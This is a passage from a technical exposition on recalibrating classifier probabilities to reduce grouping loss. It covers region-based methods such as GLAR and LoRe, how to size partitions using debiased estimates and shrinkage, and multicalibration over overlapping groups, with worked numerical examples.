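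The benefit in step 5 is an estimate of the grouping regret, the loss in decision quality that grouping loss causes. If the estimate for the whole classifier is 0.02 or less, on a scale where a correct "no" is worth 1, GLAR uses isotonic regression throughout. Otherwise it corrects only the bins whose own estimate is above 0.02. This avoids adding noise to scores that correction would barely improve.

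Under this rule, the same classifier may be corrected by region for one decision and by isotonic regression for another, because regret depends on the probability threshold at which the user acts. The same text could then get two different estimated probabilities of being hate speech. A user who needs one probability for several purposes would have to choose a rule that does not depend on the threshold.

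Binning also weakens the theorem slightly, because the proof assumes that all cases in a cell have exactly the same score. A bin merges nearby scores, which adds some grouping loss. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, 15 bins add about 0.0004. GLAR lowers grouping loss overall only if the regions remove more of it than the bins add.

GLAR is formally defined to output the average outcome in the region, which is calibrated. One passage in the paper's appendix instead describes the output as the average of the classifier's probabilities in the region, but that average isn't calibrated. In the running example, it would return the classifier's original scores, 0.4 and 0.8.

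### A separate isotonic regression in each region

Chen and colleagues developed a related method, "reconfidencing", for recalibrating the confidence scores of language models. They fit a single decision tree with at most eight leaves to the questions' embeddings from the model's top layer. They then fit a separate isotonic regression in each leaf and use it to correct the scores of new questions that fall in that leaf.

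The regions are the same at every score, whereas GLAR can draw new ones in each bin. Isotonic regression determines the score blocks from the data, so the number of bins doesn't have to be set, and neighbouring scores in a region can share labels. But the method leaves some of the explained grouping loss in place wherever a region's calibration curve decreases as the score rises.

Chen and colleagues compared the tree's regions with groups they defined by hand, using the popularity, nationality or gender of the people in the questions. At the same confidence, accuracy varied more between the tree's regions than between the hand-made groups, and some regions showed underconfidence that did not appear in the hand-made groups. The tree needs no background knowledge about the person in the question, but it does need the model's internal embeddings, which companies often do not provide for models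 available only through an online interface.

### Learned groups with their own temperatures

A tree splits the embedding on one coordinate at a time. In *Beyond Probability Partitions*, Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023) instead learn the groups together with the correction. They started with an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made the task binary by counting five of the classes as positive. After isotonic regression fitted on the test labels, the classifier was almost perfectly calibrated overall, but it was still clearly underconfident on six of the original classes and overconfident on the other four.

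Yang and colleagues feed the network's features into one additional layer, which gives each image a weight for each group. They fit this layer together with one temperature per group by minimising log-loss on validation data. They then assign each image to a group and fit the temperatures again on separate held-out data. They used only two groups, but repeated the procedure from 20 random starting points and averaged the 20 resulting probabilities. In one partition, one group consisted mainly of cats, deer and dogs. In another, one group consisted mainly of planes, ships, birds, cars, trucks and frogs, perhaps because many of these photographs share backgrounds such as sky and water.

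Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so it preserves accuracy, but this also limits what it can correct. In the running example, cases with score 0.8 in region A should get 0.5 and those with score 0.4 should get 0.1. One temperature cannot move the first score towards 0.5 and the second away from it. Platt scaling in each region could, because it can also shift the scores up or down.

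The argument for calibration also no longer holds after averaging over partitions. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* explains that the average of several calibrated classifiers is generally not calibrated. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, and two calibrated classifiers use clues that are independent given the label. If both classifiers give 0.8, their average is 0.8, but the true probability is about 0.94 because the clues reinforce each other.

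In tests on nine combinations of dataset and network, recalibrating separately within groups reduced the measured calibration error by an average of 5% compared with using a single temperature. The reduction was 9% when both methods used a more flexible version of temperature scaling. These figures cover only calibration of the top answer and do not measure how much grouping loss recalibrating within groups removed.

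### Neighbourhoods instead of regions

Regions have sharp boundaries, so two almost identical cases can get quite different outputs if a boundary runs between them. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, avoid boundaries by giving every case its own neighbourhood. Their method, LoRe (short for "local recalibration"), finds the calibration cases in the same score bin as the new case and takes a weighted average of their labels. The weight of each calibration case x′ is

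k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ / (dγ)),

where φ(x) is a list of d features from a neural network and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two such lists. Suppose a bin contains three calibration cases with labels 1, 1 and 0 and weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The output is 1.5/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.67 under histogram binning.

The bandwidth γ sets the size of the neighbourhood. As γ grows, all weights approach 1 and the method becomes histogram binning. As γ approaches 0, only the nearest case counts, and the output is that case's label, 0 or 1. If the weight is 1 for cases in the same region and 0 for all others, LoRe gives the fraction of positives in the cell, as GLAR does.

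Unlike GLAR, LoRe does not produce calibrated outputs even with unlimited data, because each output mixes in labels from cases that get a different output. Suppose a bin contains equally many cases of two types, with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If LoRe gives cases of the other type half the weight of cases of the same type, it outputs 0.4 for the first type and 0.6 for the second. The grouping loss is 0, since the types have different outputs, but the calibration loss is 0.04. Histogram binning would output 0.5 for every case, with a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.09. LoRe is better overall in this example, and a score-only recalibration of its outputs would remove the remaining error.

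Luo and colleagues found evidence of such differences in a network trained on ImageNet. In its best-calibrated score bin, average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.006, but the average error within neighbourhoods was 0.041. On the task of recognising hair type in about 200,000 photographs of faces, LoRe had a Brier score of 0.538, against 0.552 for histogram binning. Their calibration errors were similar, at 2.8% and 2.5%, so LoRe's improvement probably came from lower grouping loss. That task had almost 20,000 calibration cases. On the task of predicting violent reoffending, which had only 1,000, LoRe's Brier score was at most 0.001 better than histogram binning's.

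LoRe has to keep the calibration set and compare every new case with it. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) reduces the storage and the number of comparisons by grouping calibration cases with similar features into clusters and storing only the cluster centres. Each cluster has its own correction, and a new case gets a weighted average of these corrections, with more weight on nearby clusters. A penalty pulls every cluster's correction towards a single overall correction, so a cluster with few labels does not stray far from it. The clustering does not use the labels, so it can separate cases that look different but need the same correction, and can miss differences in outcomes within a cluster. Fitting a decision tree to the labels searches for those differences directly, but requires labelled data.

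## How fine the partition should be

Coarse regions leave residual grouping loss, and fine regions add sampling noise. The best compromise depends mainly on the number of labels.

### The cost of each additional cell

Suppose we compute the cell averages from N labelled cases. About wN of them fall in a cell that contains a share w of the population. If the true fraction of positives in the cell is m, the fraction among these cases equals m on average and has a variance of about m(1 − m)/(wN).

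The label of a new case does not depend on this estimate, so the expected squared error for a new case in the cell is

m(1 − m) + m(1 − m)/(wN).

The term m(1 − m) remains even if we know the cell's rate exactly. The other term is the price of estimating the rate. A new case falls in the cell with probability w, so the cell adds w × m(1 − m)/(wN) = m(1 − m)/N to the Brier score. The share w cancels because a small cell has a noisier average but few new cases use it. Summing over all cells gives

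sampling cost = (1/N) × Σ m(1 − m).

No cell can add more than 0.25/N to the estimation error, so the error depends mostly on the number of cells and very little on their sizes. The formula treats the number of labels in each cell as fixed, but in practice it varies by chance, which raises the error by about a tenth for cells that hold 12 labels on average.

In the running example, splitting the two score cells by region into four cells raises the sum of m(1 − m) from 0.42 to 0.68. With 100 labels, this adds 0.0026 of estimation error, far less than the 0.04 of grouping loss that the split removes.

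Real gains are often smaller. Suppose each of 15 score bins is split into five regions, making 75 cells, and m(1 − m) averages 0.17. With N labels, the 60 additional cells add 60 × 0.17/N = 10.2/N of estimation error. If the regions explain 0.005 of grouping loss, they reduce total error only above about 2,040 labels, or 27 per cell. The added error is 0.020 with 500 labels, four times the gain, and 0.001 with 10,000 labels, a fifth of the gain.

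These figures include only the labels used to compute the averages. If half of the labelled data is used to find the regions, while histogram binning can use all of it for averaging, the break-even point rises to about 4,600 labels in total.

### How quickly residual grouping loss falls

The first few regions usually remove most of the grouping loss that a feature can explain. Suppose the true probability in a score bin rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 along one feature. The variance of the true probability is then 0.4²/12 = 0.0133, and dividing the bin into J equal regions along that feature leaves 1/J² of this variance inside the regions. If the bin holds 200 labels and m(1 − m) is about 0.2, estimating the region means adds about 0.001 per region to the expected squared error.

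| Regions in the bin | Residual grouping loss | Sampling cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0010 | 0.0143 |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 | 0.0053 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

Three regions are best here. As with score bins, the optimal number of regions grows with the cube root of the number of labels, so it takes 1,600 labels in the bin to justify six regions. Using slightly too few or too many regions makes little difference, but one region is much worse than two.

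This example needs few regions because only one feature matters. If the true probability varied along ten features, halving the range of each would produce 1,024 regions. The method for finding regions therefore has to select the features that matter.

### The trade-off in measured results

*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes the same trade-off for classifiers built from decision trees. Larger trees lower the grouping loss but tend to have a higher calibration loss because each leaf has fewer observations. Sampling noise adds to the calibration loss by making each cell's output differ from the cell's true rate. Some of the noise can also add to the grouping loss. If two cells each happen to have 3 positives among 12 labels, both get 0.25, and any difference between their true rates becomes variation among cases with the same output. Because cells can tie in this way, a larger tree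 does not always give more distinct scores.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the number of regions when they recalibrated the confidence of the language model LLaMA-13B in its answers about song composers. Their tree divided the questions into 2 to 64 regions, each with its own isotonic regression. The row with one region is ordinary isotonic regression. (As in their other results, the Brier score can exceed 1 on this scale.)

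| Regions | Brier score | Calibration loss | Estimated grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3062 | 0.0031 | 0.0360 |
| 2 | 0.2652 | 0.0076 | 0.0104 |
| 4 | 0.2612 | 0.0062 | 0.0000 |
| 8 | 0.2601 | 0.0054 | 0.0000 |
| 16 | 0.2587 | 0.0056 | 0.0037 |
| 32 | 0.2544 | 0.0072 | 0.0000 |
| 64 | 0.2590 | 0.0132 | 0.0000 |

Using two regions lowered the Brier score by 0.041, and going from 2 to 32 lowered it by a further 0.011. At 64 regions the score rose again, and the calibration loss was more than twice as high as at eight. The dataset had 9,419 questions, with a quarter used for training and a quarter for validation, so with 64 regions, each had about 37 training and 37 validation questions on average. Chen and colleagues saw no significant gain beyond eight regions, the number their method uses.

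Eight regions may be too many for a small dataset. Chen and colleagues also tried their method on four sets of at most 1,000 questions each. Calibration loss was about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than with ordinary isotonic regression on all four. The Brier score improved slightly on two sets of factual questions, but worsened from 0.389 to 0.414 on a set about common misconceptions and from 0.296 to 0.326 on a set of medical questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results to the open-ended form of the questions. Too few labels could also be the cause, since eight regions would average at most 125 questions each, even before any are set aside for testing. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

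### Finding regions with a decision tree

There are too many possible partitions to compare them all, so a decision tree builds a partition one split at a time. Within a score bin, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold and makes the split that most reduces the squared error of the labels. It then repeats this within each part until it reaches a limit on the number or size of the leaves.

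If a split puts a fraction s of the cases on one side, it lowers the squared error by s(1 − s) times the squared difference between the two fractions of positives. This reduction is the variance between the two parts, so the tree chooses splits by how much grouping loss they explain. At score 0.4 in the running example, a split between clinics A and B lowers the squared error by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04.

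For tabular data, the tree can use the original columns. For neural networks, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the embeddings from the second-to-last layer, where class boundaries are simpler than in the raw pixels or words. They also tried k-means clustering, which ignores the labels.

### Separate labels for the regions and the averages

GLAR uses separate labels to choose the regions and to compute their averages, which can prevent a large error. Suppose a score bin holds 200 labelled cases that all have a true probability of 0.3, so there is no grouping loss, and x contains 50 irrelevant yes-or-no features that each split the cases evenly. For a single feature, the fractions of positives on the two sides typically differ by about 0.05 by chance. The tree picks the feature with the largest difference, which is typically about 0.16.

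If the averages come from the same labels, the outputs are 0.22 and 0.38. On the 200 cases, this lowers the Brier score by 0.08² = 0.0064, so the split appears to have found grouping loss. But on new cases both sides still have a rate of 0.3, so the split raises the Brier score by 0.0064. The problem is worse with neural network embeddings, which often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, each with many possible thresholds.

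If the averages were computed from 200 fresh labels, the useless split would remain, but both averages would be close to 0.3. Their expected squared error would be 0.0021, compared with about 0.001 for a single average over the bin.

Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, analyse this problem for trees used to find groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. The algorithm tends to put cases with extreme outcomes into the same leaf, so the leaf averages are more extreme than they would be in an independent sample. Athey and Imbens call a method "honest" if it uses separate data to choose the partition and to estimate the averages, which then behave as if the partition had been fixed in advance. In their simulations, confidence intervals from honest trees contained the true effect as often as they should, with little loss of accuracy.

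The usual split of the data is half and half, as *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) describes. When Perez-Lebel and colleagues measured grouping loss in image classifiers, they also gave both halves the same distribution of scores, so each half has enough cases in every bin.

Splitting the data makes the tree cruder and the averages noisier. To use every label for both building a tree and estimating averages, one could swap the halves, build a second tree and average the two outputs for each case. But the result would generally not be calibrated, as with averaging over several partitions.

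### Estimating the explained grouping loss

Before correcting any scores, it is useful to know how much grouping loss a partition explains. In a score bin with n labels, let region j hold n_j labels, of which a fraction μ̂_j are positive, and let ĉ be the fraction of positives in the whole bin. The obvious estimate replaces the true rates with these fractions:

plug-in estimate = Σ (n_j/n)(μ̂_j − ĉ)².

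This estimate is usually too high, even with separate labels for the regions and the averages, because noise makes the region averages differ even when the true rates are equal. Expanding the square gives Σ (n_j/n) μ̂_j² − ĉ². The square of a noisy average is too large, on average, by the variance of that average. For a region with true rate μ_j this variance is μ_j(1 − μ_j)/n_j, and for the whole bin, with true rate c, it is c(1 − c)/n. The bias of the plug-in estimate is therefore

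(1/n) × [Σ μ_j(1 − μ_j) − c(1 − c)].

If J regions all have the same rate m, the bias is (J − 1) × m(1 − m)/n. With five regions of 12 labels each and m(1 − m) = 0.17, the plug-in estimate averages 0.011 even though there is no grouping loss. The bias is negative only when the regions are nearly pure, for example when almost nobody in one of two regions is positive and almost everybody in the other is, and it is then very small.

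Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of the bias:

noise term = Σ (n_j/n) × μ̂_j(1 − μ̂_j)/(n_j − 1) − ĉ(1 − ĉ)/(n − 1).

Dividing by n_j − 1 instead of n_j corrects for the sample average lying closer to its own sample than the true rate does. It also requires at least two labels in every region. Suppose a bin holds 40 labels, with 2 positives among 20 in region A and 10 among 20 in region B. The plug-in estimate is 0.04, the noise term is 0.0036 and the debiased estimate is 0.0364. The estimate for the whole classifier is the average over bins, weighted by the number of labels in each.

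The formula applies to the Brier score. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the plug-in estimate of squared calibration error is also biased, and tests that use it reject well-calibrated models too often.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

The estimate also needs a correction for the grouping loss that binning creates. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth calibration curve, compute its variance inside each bin and subtract the average of these variances.

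The grouping loss of the original classifier equals the explained grouping loss of the binned classifier, minus the part that binning created, plus the residual grouping loss inside the cells. The residual part is unknown but cannot be negative. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower bound:

grouping loss ≥ explained grouping loss − grouping loss from binning.

To certify a model as free of grouping loss, one would need an upper bound as well, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues do not have.

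The bound can be negative when binning creates more variation than the regions explain. For the Inception network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the estimated bound was −0.007 before isotonic regression and 0.001 afterwards. Inception was badly miscalibrated at first, so the correction for binning was probably large. Recalibrating the scores before measuring grouping loss avoids much of this problem.

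The inequality holds for the true quantities. An estimate from a limited number of labels can exceed the true grouping loss by chance.

### The simulation and the advice on cell size

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data, for which they knew the true probabilities and hence the exact grouping loss. The classifier was calibrated and had the form of a neural network's last layer. They first varied the number of labels per region with the number of bins fixed, then varied the number of bins with 30 labels per region.

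With enough regions, the corrected estimate was a tight lower bound on the true grouping loss. The plug-in estimate, which lacks both corrections, was far too high. The estimator failed when regions were so small that some had fewer than two labels. Using too few bins was also a problem, because wide bins themselves create a lot of grouping loss.

They recommend about 15 bins and as many regions as possible while keeping a low risk that any region has fewer than two labels. This typically means about a dozen labels per region. In their tests on image classifiers, they were more cautious and used 30 labels per region.

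This advice is for measuring grouping loss, and a partition that is good for measurement can be too fine for correcting scores. Measurement needs only one total, and debiasing removes the noise from it on average, but a correction gives each new case the noisy average of its own cell. With 12 labels per cell and m(1 − m) = 0.17, this noise adds 0.17/12 = 0.014 to the expected squared error. Histogram binning with 60 labels per bin adds only 0.003, so the regions have to reduce grouping loss by more than 0.011 to improve on it. After isotonic regression, only five of the 15 image classifiers in the ImageNet-R test had an estimated grouping loss above that level.

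### The net gain from a split

The same noise term that corrects the estimate also measures the additional cost of using the regions. Let G be the true explained grouping loss in a bin. Replacing the bin average with region averages lowers the expected Brier score there by G, but the region averages have a sampling cost of (1/n) Σ μ_j(1 − μ_j), while the bin average costs only c(1 − c)/n. The additional cost is the difference between these two amounts, which is exactly the bias of the plug-in estimate. Calling it B, we get

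net gain = G − B.

The plug-in estimate averages G + B, and the debiased estimate averages G. We therefore estimate the net gain by subtracting the noise term from the debiased estimate, or equivalently by subtracting it twice from the plug-in estimate. The table applies this to a bin with two regions of 20 labels each. In every row, 12 of the 40 labels are positive.

| Positives in A and B | Plug-in estimate | Noise term | Debiased estimate | Estimated net gain |
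|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | 0.0400 | 0.0036 | 0.0364 | 0.0329 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.0100 | 0.0051 | 0.0049 | −0.0003 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | −0.0030 | −0.0086 |

With 4 and 8 positives, the best estimate is that some grouping loss exists, but 40 labels are too few for the split to be expected to reduce the overall error. With 160 labels and the same fractions, the noise term would be about 0.0013, and the split would be expected to reduce it.

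Athey and Imbens make the same two subtractions in the criterion for their tree. The criterion is the average of the squared leaf means minus (1/N₁ + 1/N₂) times the sum of the variances within the leaves, where N₁ is the number of cases used to build the tree and N₂ the number used to estimate the averages. The 1/N₁ term corrects the upward bias of the squared means, and the 1/N₂ term accounts for the noise in the later estimates. An ordinary tree's criterion has neither term, so every additional split appears to help.

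The comparison so far is with histogram binning in the same bins. Isotonic regression merges scores differently, so a cautious comparison assumes that it recovers the calibration curve perfectly. The gain from the regions, before sampling noise, then equals the lower bound from the previous section. This bound may understate the classifier's total grouping loss, but it correctly measures how much this partition can remove.

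The estimated net gain is uncertain. In the row with 4 and 8 positives, the difference of 0.2 between the two fractions has a standard error of 0.14. Adding up the estimates over all bins is therefore more reliable than judging each bin separately. Correcting only the bins with the highest estimates also brings back some selection bias if the averages are computed from the same labels, because some of those bins rank high by luck.

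### Minimum leaf size

The simplest protection against small cells is a minimum number of labels per leaf. This minimum determines how small a difference in rates the partition can usefully correct. If a split produces two leaves of h labels each, with rates d above and d below their common average m, it reduces the expected squared error by d² but adds about m(1 − m)/(2h) in estimation error. For m(1 − m) = 0.17, splitting into leaves of 12 labels helps only if their rates differ by more than about 0.17. With 30 labels the difference must exceed 0.11, and with 200 labels 0.04.

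The limit applies to the half of the data that builds the tree. A leaf with 30 cases in that half will usually have about 30 in the other, but sometimes 20 or 40, and a very small leaf may have none. *Uncertainty Quantification in Ensembles of Honest Regression Trees using Generalized Fiducial Inference* (2019) describes a fallback in which an empty leaf takes its prediction from a parent node, the larger group that the tree split to create it. For recalibration, the last resort is the average of the whole score bin.

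### Shrinking cell averages

A minimum leaf size either accepts a cell's average or rejects the cell. Shrinkage instead mixes the cell's average with the bin's average, giving the cell more weight the more labels it has:

output = (n_j μ̂_j + k ĉ)/(n_j + k).

This is the same as adding k imaginary cases to the cell, with the bin's fraction of positives. The best k balances the noise in the cell average against the real differences between cells. If the true rates of the cells vary around the bin average with variance G, the expected squared error is lowest at

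k = m(1 − m)/G.

If m(1 − m) = 0.17 and G = 0.01, then k = 17. A cell with 6 positives among 12 labels, in a bin with an average of 0.3, then gets an estimate of (6 + 17 × 0.3)/(12 + 17) = 0.38 instead of its raw average of 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.014 for the raw cell average, 0.010 for the bin average and 0.006 for the mixture. If k is right and the bin average is accurate, the mixture always has a lower expected squared error than either average alone.

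The debiased estimate of explained grouping loss can be used as G. If this estimate is zero or negative, the formula gives every cell its bin's average, which is the same as histogram binning. With many labels per cell, k has little effect and the output approaches the raw cell average.

Shrinkage also improves calibration when cells are small. Most cells with 50% positives among 12 labels have true rates closer to the bin average, because a cell is more likely to reach an extreme fraction when chance pushes it in that direction. The raw fractions are therefore too extreme on average.

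*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations of treatment effects, which pose the same estimation problem as classifier scores. Methods that pooled information across groups performed well when the groups were small, but correcting each group separately did better when they were large. Shrinkage moves from pooling to separate corrections as the number of labels grows.

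### Cross-validation

Cross-validation selects the number of regions, the minimum leaf size or k by comparing several values on data not used to fit the correction. A typical procedure divides the labelled data into five parts. For each candidate setting, it builds the regions and computes their averages from four parts, measures the Brier score on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The final correction uses the setting with the lowest average score and is fitted to all the data.

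The number of regions should be chosen by a proper score such as the Brier score or log-loss, because calibration loss and grouping loss each measure only one side of the trade-off. In Chen and colleagues' results for song composers, calibration loss was lowest with a single region. Estimated grouping loss was 0 at 4, 8, 32 and 64 regions, so it could not distinguish between them. The Brier score, which includes both errors, was lowest at 32.

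Small differences in the Brier score are hard to detect. If two corrections typically differ by 0.07 in their outputs, which corresponds to an explained grouping loss of 0.005, the difference between their measured Brier scores has a standard error of about 0.0013 on 2,000 test cases. That is small enough to detect an improvement of 0.005 but not one of 0.001. When several settings are within one standard error of the best, a common rule is to choose the coarsest, because it has fewer averages to estimate and check.

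## Multicalibration: correcting many overlapping groups

A partition puts each case in exactly one region, but a patient belongs to overlapping groups, such as a clinic, an age band and a diagnosis. Recalibrating separately for each group would give one patient several scores, and partitioning by every combination of groups multiplies the number of cells. Multicalibration lets the groups overlap and requires a single score that is calibrated within each one.

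### The definition

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. It describes a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the score is calibrated for the community but far too low for the members who are likely to repay. To protect them, the score would also have to be calibrated for that smaller group.

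For a tolerance α, a score is α-calibrated on a group if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group, the remaining cases with each score value v have an average true probability within α of v. Setting cases aside allows for score values that very few members of the group receive. A score is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on each of them.

Groups may overlap, but they must be identifiable from the input x. For example, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest using all groups defined by combinations of four attributes, or all groups that a small decision tree can identify. The true probability q(x) is multicalibrated on any collection of groups, so their calibration requirements never conflict.

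The collection should include the group of all cases. Calibration in every region of a partition implies calibration overall, but calibration on every one of several overlapping groups does not. Suppose three equal sets of cases all have a score of 0.5, with true rates of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. One group contains the first two sets and another contains the last two. Both groups have a rate of 0.5, so the score is calibrated on each, but the overall rate is 0.57.

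### Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement

Multiaccuracy requires only that the average score in each group match the average outcome there. If everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5, a classifier that scores half of them 1 and half 0 has the right average, but every score is wrong.

Adding overall calibration to multiaccuracy gives "calibrated multiaccuracy", which Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* as a less demanding substitute for multicalibration. It rules out the 0-and-1 classifier, but it can still leave grouping loss that is detectable from the groups. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.3 and 0.7 equally often in each of two equally large regions. In region A the true rate is 0.5 at both scores, and in region B it is 0.1 at the lower score and 0.9 at the higher one. Overall, 30% of cases with score 0.3 and 70% of cases with score 0.7 are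 positive, so the classifier is calibrated. The average score and the average outcome are both 0.5 in each region, so it is also multiaccurate. But at either score, one region's rate is 0.2 above the score and the other's is 0.2 below it, which gives a grouping loss of 0.04 that multicalibration on A and B would not allow.

Multiaccuracy is enough when a score is off by the same amount everywhere in a group. In the running example, the scores are 0.3 too high throughout region A and 0.1 too low throughout region B, so one shift per region corrects them.

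### The algorithm

For overlapping groups, a cell will mean the cases in one group at one score level, so the cells of different groups can share cases. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looks for a cell with the wrong average, corrects it and looks again:

1. Divide the scores into levels, for example of width 0.1. The original version starts with a score of 0.5 for every case, but one can also start from an existing classifier.
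2. For each group and each level, collect the cases in that cell. Skip the cell if it holds too small a share of the group.
3. Compare the cell's average score with its average outcome.
4. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every score in the cell. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no cell needs a correction, then give all cases at the same level their average score.

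Scoring a new case means applying the same shifts in the same order, which requires only the case's original score and group memberships.

In the running example, the groups are regions A and B, and the tolerance is 0.05. Each cell holds a quarter of the cases.

| Correction | Gap | Mass × gap² | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 in A becomes 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.0225 | 0.1975 |
| 0.8 in A becomes 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0225 | 0.1750 |
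| 0.4 in B becomes 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1725 |
| 0.8 in B becomes 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1700 |

The four shifts remove all of the calibration loss (0.01) and all of the grouping loss (0.04), a total of 0.05. If the collection also includes the group of all cases and the algorithm starts there, it first moves 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.7. Those two shifts remove the calibration loss, and four more remove the grouping loss.

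With a tolerance of 0.15, the algorithm would stop after the two corrections in region A, leaving scores of 0.1 and 0.5 in A and 0.4 and 0.8 in B. The grouping loss would then be 0 because each cell has its own score, and score-only recalibration could remove the remaining calibration loss of 0.005.

### Why the algorithm stops

Each shift lowers the Brier score by at least the cell's mass times the squared gap. Let a cell have mass w, and let δ be its average true probability minus its average score. Adding δ to every score f in the cell changes the average squared distance to q from E[(f − q)²] to

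E[(f + δ − q)²] = E[(f − q)²] + 2δ E[f − q] + δ² = E[(f − q)²] − δ².

The last step uses E[f − q] = −δ. The cell holds a share w of all cases, so the overall error falls by wδ². Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 cannot raise the error, because q is always between 0 and 1.

The squared distance E[(f − q)²] equals the calibration loss plus the grouping loss, which gives a limit on the number of shifts. If every corrected cell has a mass of at least w₀ and a gap of more than α, then

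number of shifts ≤ (CL + GL) / (w₀α²).

In the running example, this allows at most 80 shifts with a tolerance of 0.05, and the algorithm needs four. If the smallest group in a larger problem held 10% of cases and the smallest cell held 1% of its group, the same starting error of 0.05 would allow up to 5,000 shifts with a tolerance of 0.1.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate each gap from labels. If the estimate is off by η, the shift lowers the error by w(δ² − η²), so it helps only if the estimation error is smaller than the gap. Earlier shifts determine which cells exist later, so a label can influence both the choice of a cell and the estimate of its average. GLAR avoids this problem by splitting its data.

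Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit overfitting by restricting the information the algorithm gets about the labels. The algorithm submits a cell's current average score and receives either a message that the score is close enough or a noisy estimate of the true rate. The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, which bound the influence of any single label and therefore overfitting.

### Shifts that interfere with each other

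When groups overlap, correcting one can miscalibrate another. Suppose the outcome is a disease and the collection of groups is smokers, over-65s and everyone. A quarter of patients fall into each combination of smoking status and age group. The true rate is 0.2 for patients who are neither smokers nor over 65, 0.4 for those who are only one of these, and 0.6 for those who are both. Every patient starts with a score of 0.4. One possible run follows.

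| Cell corrected | Neither | Smoker only | Over-65 only | Both | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| Smokers at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Over-65s at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0025 |
| Smokers at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0025 |
| Everyone at 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.0033 |
| Smokers at 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.0011 |
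| Over-65s at 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0011 |
| Everyone at 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0044 |

The score for younger smokers starts out correct, then twice becomes wrong and is corrected again. The algorithm still cannot cycle, because the total error falls at every step. The seven shifts reduce that error by 0.02, which is the entire grouping loss of the constant score. The final scores match all four true rates, although the collection contains no group for any of the four combinations.

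### What multicalibration does to grouping loss

For groups that form a partition, there is an exact relation. Let f_P be the average outcome in each cell, as in GLAR. Among cases with the same score, f_P averages to the calibration curve c, so

E[(f − f_P)²] = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − f_P)²] = CL + explained GL.

The left side is the average squared gap over all cells. No gap is larger than 1, so its square is at most its absolute value. Define the calibration error of a region as the sum, over its cells, of mass times absolute gap. Then

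CL + explained GL ≤ sum of the calibration errors of all regions.

A score that is exactly calibrated in every region therefore has no calibration loss and no explained grouping loss. The inequality can be loose. In the running example, the calibration errors of 0.15 in region A and 0.05 in region B sum to 0.20, while the calibration loss and explained grouping loss sum to 0.05. If no gap exceeds a tolerance α, the two losses sum to at most α², or 0.0025 for α = 0.05. The variation inside the cells remains, as it does after GLAR.

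Perez-Lebel and colleagues present GLAR as a multicalibration method. Its regions do not overlap, so it can correct all of them in one pass.

Suppose a score is calibrated on everyone and on each of several overlapping groups, one of which is smokers. At each score level, the number of positives matches the number the score predicts, both in total and among smokers, so it must also match among non-smokers. Splitting the cases into smokers and non-smokers therefore explains no grouping loss. The same is true of every other group in the collection, but splitting the cases by several groups at once may still explain some.

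### Why to calibrate first

Multicalibration lowers total error, but it can raise grouping loss if the original scores are miscalibrated. Let h be the corrected score. Because no shift increases the squared distance to q,

CL(h) + GL(h) ≤ CL(f) + GL(f), and so GL(h) ≤ GL(f) + CL(f).

Suppose half the cases have a score of 0.4 and a true probability of 0.6, and the other half have a score of 0.6 and a true probability of 0.8. The calibration loss is 0.04 and the grouping loss is 0. If the algorithm first moves 0.4 to 0.6, all cases have the same score and their average true probability is 0.7, so the next shift moves them all to 0.7. The result is calibrated and has a lower total error, but its grouping loss is 0.01. Moving 0.6 to 0.8 first would have led to the correct scores of 0.6 and 0.8.

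Score-only recalibration corrects all levels at once, so the result does not depend on their order. Afterward, CL(f) is 0 and the bound becomes GL(h) ≤ GL(f). The bound excludes estimation error and the small grouping loss that rounding, like binning, adds.

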